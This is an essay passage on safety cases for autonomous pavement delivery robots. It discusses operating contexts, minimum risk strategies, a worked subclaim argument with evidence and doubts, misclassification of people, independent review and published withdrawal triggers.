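In the second stage, Hawkins and colleagues define a hazardous scenario by the situation and the robot's decision, and treat the robot's belief only as a possible cause. This is useful for a robot that often misjudges people. "The robot drives on with a person inside its stopping distance" is one hazard, whether the robot took that person for a vandal, a customer or a shadow. A safeguard that works for all three is more useful than better recognition of any one. The guidance also lists stopping and waiting as a possible obstruction hazard, so a developer who follows it can't assume that a standstill is safe.

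The third stage depends on a judgement about how safe the robot must be, which SACE leaves to others. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver, and no option won a majority. It is even harder to find a suitable comparison for a pavement robot. A courier on foot hardly ever injures anyone, so matching one would be a very strict standard, while matching a courier who cycles on the pavement would be a much looser one.

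### Defining the operating context

The safety case applies only inside the operating context, so a developer can make it look stronger by narrowing the context. If the developer described a context in which nobody interferes with the robot, people would still kick it, but the safety case would contain no evidence about what happens next. The context should therefore include blocking, chasing and kicking. Hawkins and colleagues similarly tell developers to include encounters with people who have nothing to do with the robot's task.

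Regulators have noticed the same difficulty. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) reports on a workshop at the University of Manchester in September 2024, where six UK regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what makes autonomous robots hard to assure, what evidence they expect and how safety cases should differ from ordinary ones. Participants raised trespassers as a factor that nobody controls. The workshop recorded the concerns of invited experts and did not measure how often the problem occurs. The difficulty is worse on a pavement, because the people who get in the robot's way there aren't trespassing.

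The developer also has to decide how much detail to include. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, recommend starting with a rough description and adding detail only when the safety analysis shows that it matters. "Moisture" is enough at first, because the developer doesn't yet know whether the danger will be a wet lens or a slippery floor. They reject listing every object the robot might meet, with its size, colour and texture.

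For a delivery robot, "people" is too broad an entry. Adults and children need separate entries because children are shorter, lighter and more likely to double back. Dogs of all breeds can share one entry, but dogs on leads need their own because a lead can catch in a wheel. A description for the example robot might also include slopes of up to 1 in 12, wet leaves, darkness and people running at up to 4 m/s, and exclude snow and railway lines.

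### When the robot leaves its operating context

A robot can leave its context by going somewhere it shouldn't, or by standing still while its surroundings change, as when rain turns to snow or a match ends and a quiet street fills with people. Hawkins and colleagues require an argument that the robot will detect this, stay acceptably safe outside the context, and make the transition safely.

Often the robot can't measure the boundary directly and has to use a substitute. The guidance gives the example of a car that judges heavy rain by the speed of its automatic wipers. A delivery robot could detect ice from wheels that turn further than the robot moves. These measurements are late and imprecise, so the robot should act before it reaches the real limit. A drone that can safely fly in winds of 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit. As with the safety layer's switching rule, the robot should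 also wait a little before it treats conditions as normal again.

Once the robot is outside the conditions it was designed for, it follows a *minimum risk strategy*. Sometimes the best strategy is to return to those conditions, as when a submersible that has sunk too deep rises. A delivery robot can do this by leaving a street that isn't on its map. If snow makes returning impossible, it should slow down, move to the edge of the pavement if the way is clear, stop and call its operator.

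The robot can't rely on its operator alone, though. The guidance reports that drivers who take over from an autonomous car can need around 35 seconds to steer it steadily. Remote operators of slow robots may be quicker, but somebody running at 4 m/s covers 140 metres in 35 seconds, so the robot has to be safe by itself for at least that long.

Restarting needs as much care as stopping. Hawkins and colleagues say that a system should never begin operating autonomously while it is outside its operating context. A robot would break this rule if somebody covered it with a coat, dragged it into the road and took the coat off, and it then resumed its route.

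### From unknown to known

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers harm that happens even though nothing has broken. For example, a lidar with no fault may still fail to detect glass. The standard calls this the *safety of the intended functionality* and divides everything that could happen into four areas. The examples here are for a delivery robot.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
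| **Known** | Someone stands in front of the robot on a wide pavement, and it waits | The robot waits on a kerb ramp that a wheelchair user needs |
| **Unknown** | Someone ties balloons to the robot, which nobody had considered, and it drives normally | Someone ties the robot to a railing, which nobody had considered, and it drives off |

Developers shrink the known unsafe area by fixing the problems they have found, and the unknown unsafe area by searching for new ones in simulation, in pilots and in the logs. They can never show that the unknown area is empty, but they can show that they now find few new problems despite long and varied searches.

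Suppose teenagers tie a waiting robot to a railing with a cord. The robot sets off, the cord tightens at shin height across the pavement and a passer-by trips. The robot's force limit cuts the motors, but the robot has touched nobody, so its contact sensors record nothing. The prank then moves through the areas as follows:

1. The passer-by complains. An engineer compares the time with the logs and finds that the motors cut out at that moment. The prank is now known and unsafe.
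2. The company keeps its robots away from that street in the evenings.
3. The engineers write down the hazardous scenario: the robot is waiting, a cord is attached to it, and it decides to set off.
4. They change the software. When the wheels meet unexpected resistance, the robot rolls back a few centimetres to slacken whatever is holding it, provided nobody is behind it, and calls the operator.
5. They test this with cords, dog leads and bicycle locks at several heights, and keep these as regression tests. If the robot passes, the prank is known and safe, at least for things like those they tested.

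The company found out about the prank only because the passer-by complained. Other companies will not know about it unless the first one tells them.

### A worked argument

A developer can defend the claim that, within its operating context, the robot doesn't injure a person who chases it, either by moving into them or by stopping somewhere dangerous. No developer could support the broader claim that "a person who chases the robot is not injured by it", because a runner can be hurt by colliding with a robot that is standing still. The narrower claim could have five subclaims.

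| Subclaim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Detection:** the robot measures the distance to anyone nearby, on every side | Tests with adult and child-sized dummies, in rain and darkness | The software takes a child for an object that can't move |
| **Stopping:** the robot is at rest before contact | The passive-safety proof, brake tests and speed logs | Someone runs faster than the proof assumes |
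| **Safe state:** the place where it stops endangers nobody | Route surveys, trials at crossings and a record of where robots stopped | The map is wrong, or the robot has lost its position on it |
| **Communication:** the person can tell that the robot has stopped and will stay there | Trials in which strangers say what they expect it to do next | Someone who is running and shouting won't read a screen |
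| **Operator response:** after contact, the robot stays still until an operator has checked that everyone is clear | Drills, response times and tests of the software lock | The operator is busy, or misses a child crouching behind the robot |

The doubt about detection comes from a compromise that nearly every developer will have to make. A safety layer that treated every object as something that might start running at 4 m/s would keep the example robot from moving whenever it was 0.4 metres from a lamp post, so the developer has to exempt some objects. If the software exempts whatever it classifies as a bin, it may mistake a crouching child for one and remove the protection. A safer rule exempts only fixed objects that are exactly where the map shows them. The robot will then be slow around real bins, and some deliveries will be late.

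The example robot may not stop in time if a teenager runs towards it. Many teenagers can run at 6 m/s. Driving at 1.5 m/s, the robot would need about 6.2 metres to be sure of stopping for one, but it would leave only 4.4 metres. If the runner came from behind, the robot would have almost stopped when they met, because it would have been moving away. If a second teenager ran at it from the front, it would still be moving at about 0.6 m/s. The developer can assume a faster runner and make the robot drive more slowly near people, or show that contact with the robot at about 0.6 m/s rarely injures anyone. The second option would need separate evidence, especially for small children and people with poor balance.

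The safe-state subclaim failed in Pittsburgh in 2019, when a Starship robot waited on a kerb ramp because of what the company called a mapping error. A survey of each route would probably find most such errors, but not those created by pavement works after the survey.

Developers tend to examine the last subclaim least. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, criticise safety arguments that focus on technical performance and neglect the people and organisations around the machine. Hawkins and colleagues list several ways a handover to a person can go wrong. People miss things because watching a machine that rarely needs help is dull. Operators who seldom take over lose the skill. Operators may also misunderstand what the robot is doing and overrule it when it is right. A drill on a quiet morning with a rested operator will reveal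 little of this.

The argument is stronger if its conclusion depends on fewer subclaims. Suppose the developer is 95% sure of each. If the conclusion needs all five, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. If it needs only detection, stopping and the safe state, that chance is at most 15%. Communication and the operator can still make injuries less likely, but the argument doesn't depend on them. It can leave them out only if the robot stays locked when no operator answers and the safety layer checks every movement after an operator releases the robot.

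### If the robot misreads the person completely

Suppose a woman runs after the robot to warn it about a van reversing out of a driveway ahead, and the software classifies her as a thief.

Detection and stopping still work if the software misjudges what a person wants, because they depend only on the robot measuring the person's distance and coming to rest before the person reaches it. Operator response also still works if a physical event such as contact triggers the call. It would not if the robot called only when the software classified the person's behavior as an attack, since the software might mistakenly classify a real attack as a game.

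The safe state only partly holds. The robot will stop on the pavement and not in the road, but it may stop in the van's path, and the woman may step in front of the van to pull the robot away. Stopping clear of driveways, as advised earlier, helps because the robot can do it without understanding her. Communication fails altogether if the robot answers her warning with a message about theft.

The software could make a worse error and not recognise her as a person at all. Detection and stopping would then still work only if the safety layer keeps the robot away from unidentified objects, which is why the exemption for bins matters so much.

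The same division helps when the software changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many companies rely on AI models from outside suppliers and have no control over updates to them. An update to a delivery robot's vision-language model could change how it interprets a shout, and tests of the old model would be weak evidence about the new one. The update wouldn't affect the subclaims about distance and braking, provided the model has no influence on the safety layer.

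### Can a safety case excuse a decision already taken?

A company usually starts writing its safety case after it has hired staff, built robots and announced a launch date. The engineers know which conclusion their managers want, and they can find evidence for almost any subclaim and leave out what doesn't fit. The result may look more convincing than an admission that nobody knows whether the responses will hold.

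In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. A company whose delivery robots have made millions of trips could easily make the same assumption about them.

The people at risk also have no part in the decision. Li Gordon-Washington, for example, had not agreed to anything. Hawkins and colleagues note that those who bear a risk are often not those who judge it acceptable, so they say the basis for that judgement should be written down and communicated.

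One reply is independent review. Under SACE, a company's own staff may review a low-risk design, but a high-risk one may need outside reviewers. Outsiders can still be too lenient if the company pays them and chooses what they see. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check safety cases, and that a registry store the approved versions so that overseers can compare systems and trace changes. Other delivery robot companies could also use such a registry to learn about the cord and the railing.

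A company can also publish its doubts alongside its claims, as in the table above. This makes a weak subclaim harder to hide and gives a reviewer somewhere to start. But engineers can list harmless doubts and omit the serious ones, so the reviewer should look for unlisted doubts and try to make the robot fail.

Incident reports provide a check on the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. They are currently hard to get, as Gordon-Washington's struggle to report her collision showed, and the figures companies give often measure something else. Serve reports how many deliveries its robots complete, and Starship's chief executive says that nobody has stolen one of its robots. A robot could knock somebody over and still count as a success on both measures. A useful report would give the number of contacts with people, whether the robot was moving, how badly anyone was hurt and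 the total number of encounters.

SACE covers only the work done before the robots enter service. After that, developers need something like SCSWG's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Complex Systems* (2025), which deals with behaviour that nobody could predict by examining a system's parts. A craze for tying robots to railings is an example, since it depends as much on the public and what they see online as on the robot.

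The most convincing reply to the objection is a set of triggers for withdrawing or restricting the robots, which the company publishes before the launch. The thresholds here are invented:

| What the records show | What the company does |
| --- | --- |
| A moving robot injures someone | Withdraws every robot with the same software until engineers can explain the injury |
| A moving robot touches someone without injuring them | Withdraws that robot and suspends the route until engineers have checked the logs |
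| People run faster than 4 m/s in more than 1 in 1,000 encounters | Assumes a higher speed in the safety layer, which slows the robots near people |
| More than 1 in 100 urgent calls wait longer than a minute for an operator | Runs fewer robots until it has more operators |
| A new kind of interference appears twice in a week | Keeps robots away from the area until engineers have analysed it |

Most of these triggers depend on what the robots and operators do, because if the company withdrew its robots after a certain number of kicks, anybody who disliked them could shut down the service in an afternoon. Under the last trigger, two pranks would still close an area for a few days, but the company would lose some deliveries and nobody would get hurt.

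Managers will be tempted to reinterpret a trigger when acting on it would cost them money. Somebody outside the company, such as the city that permits the robots, should therefore receive the same records and have the power to enforce the withdrawal. Otherwise, after a robot had hurt somebody, the company would again be deciding whether its own robots were safe.
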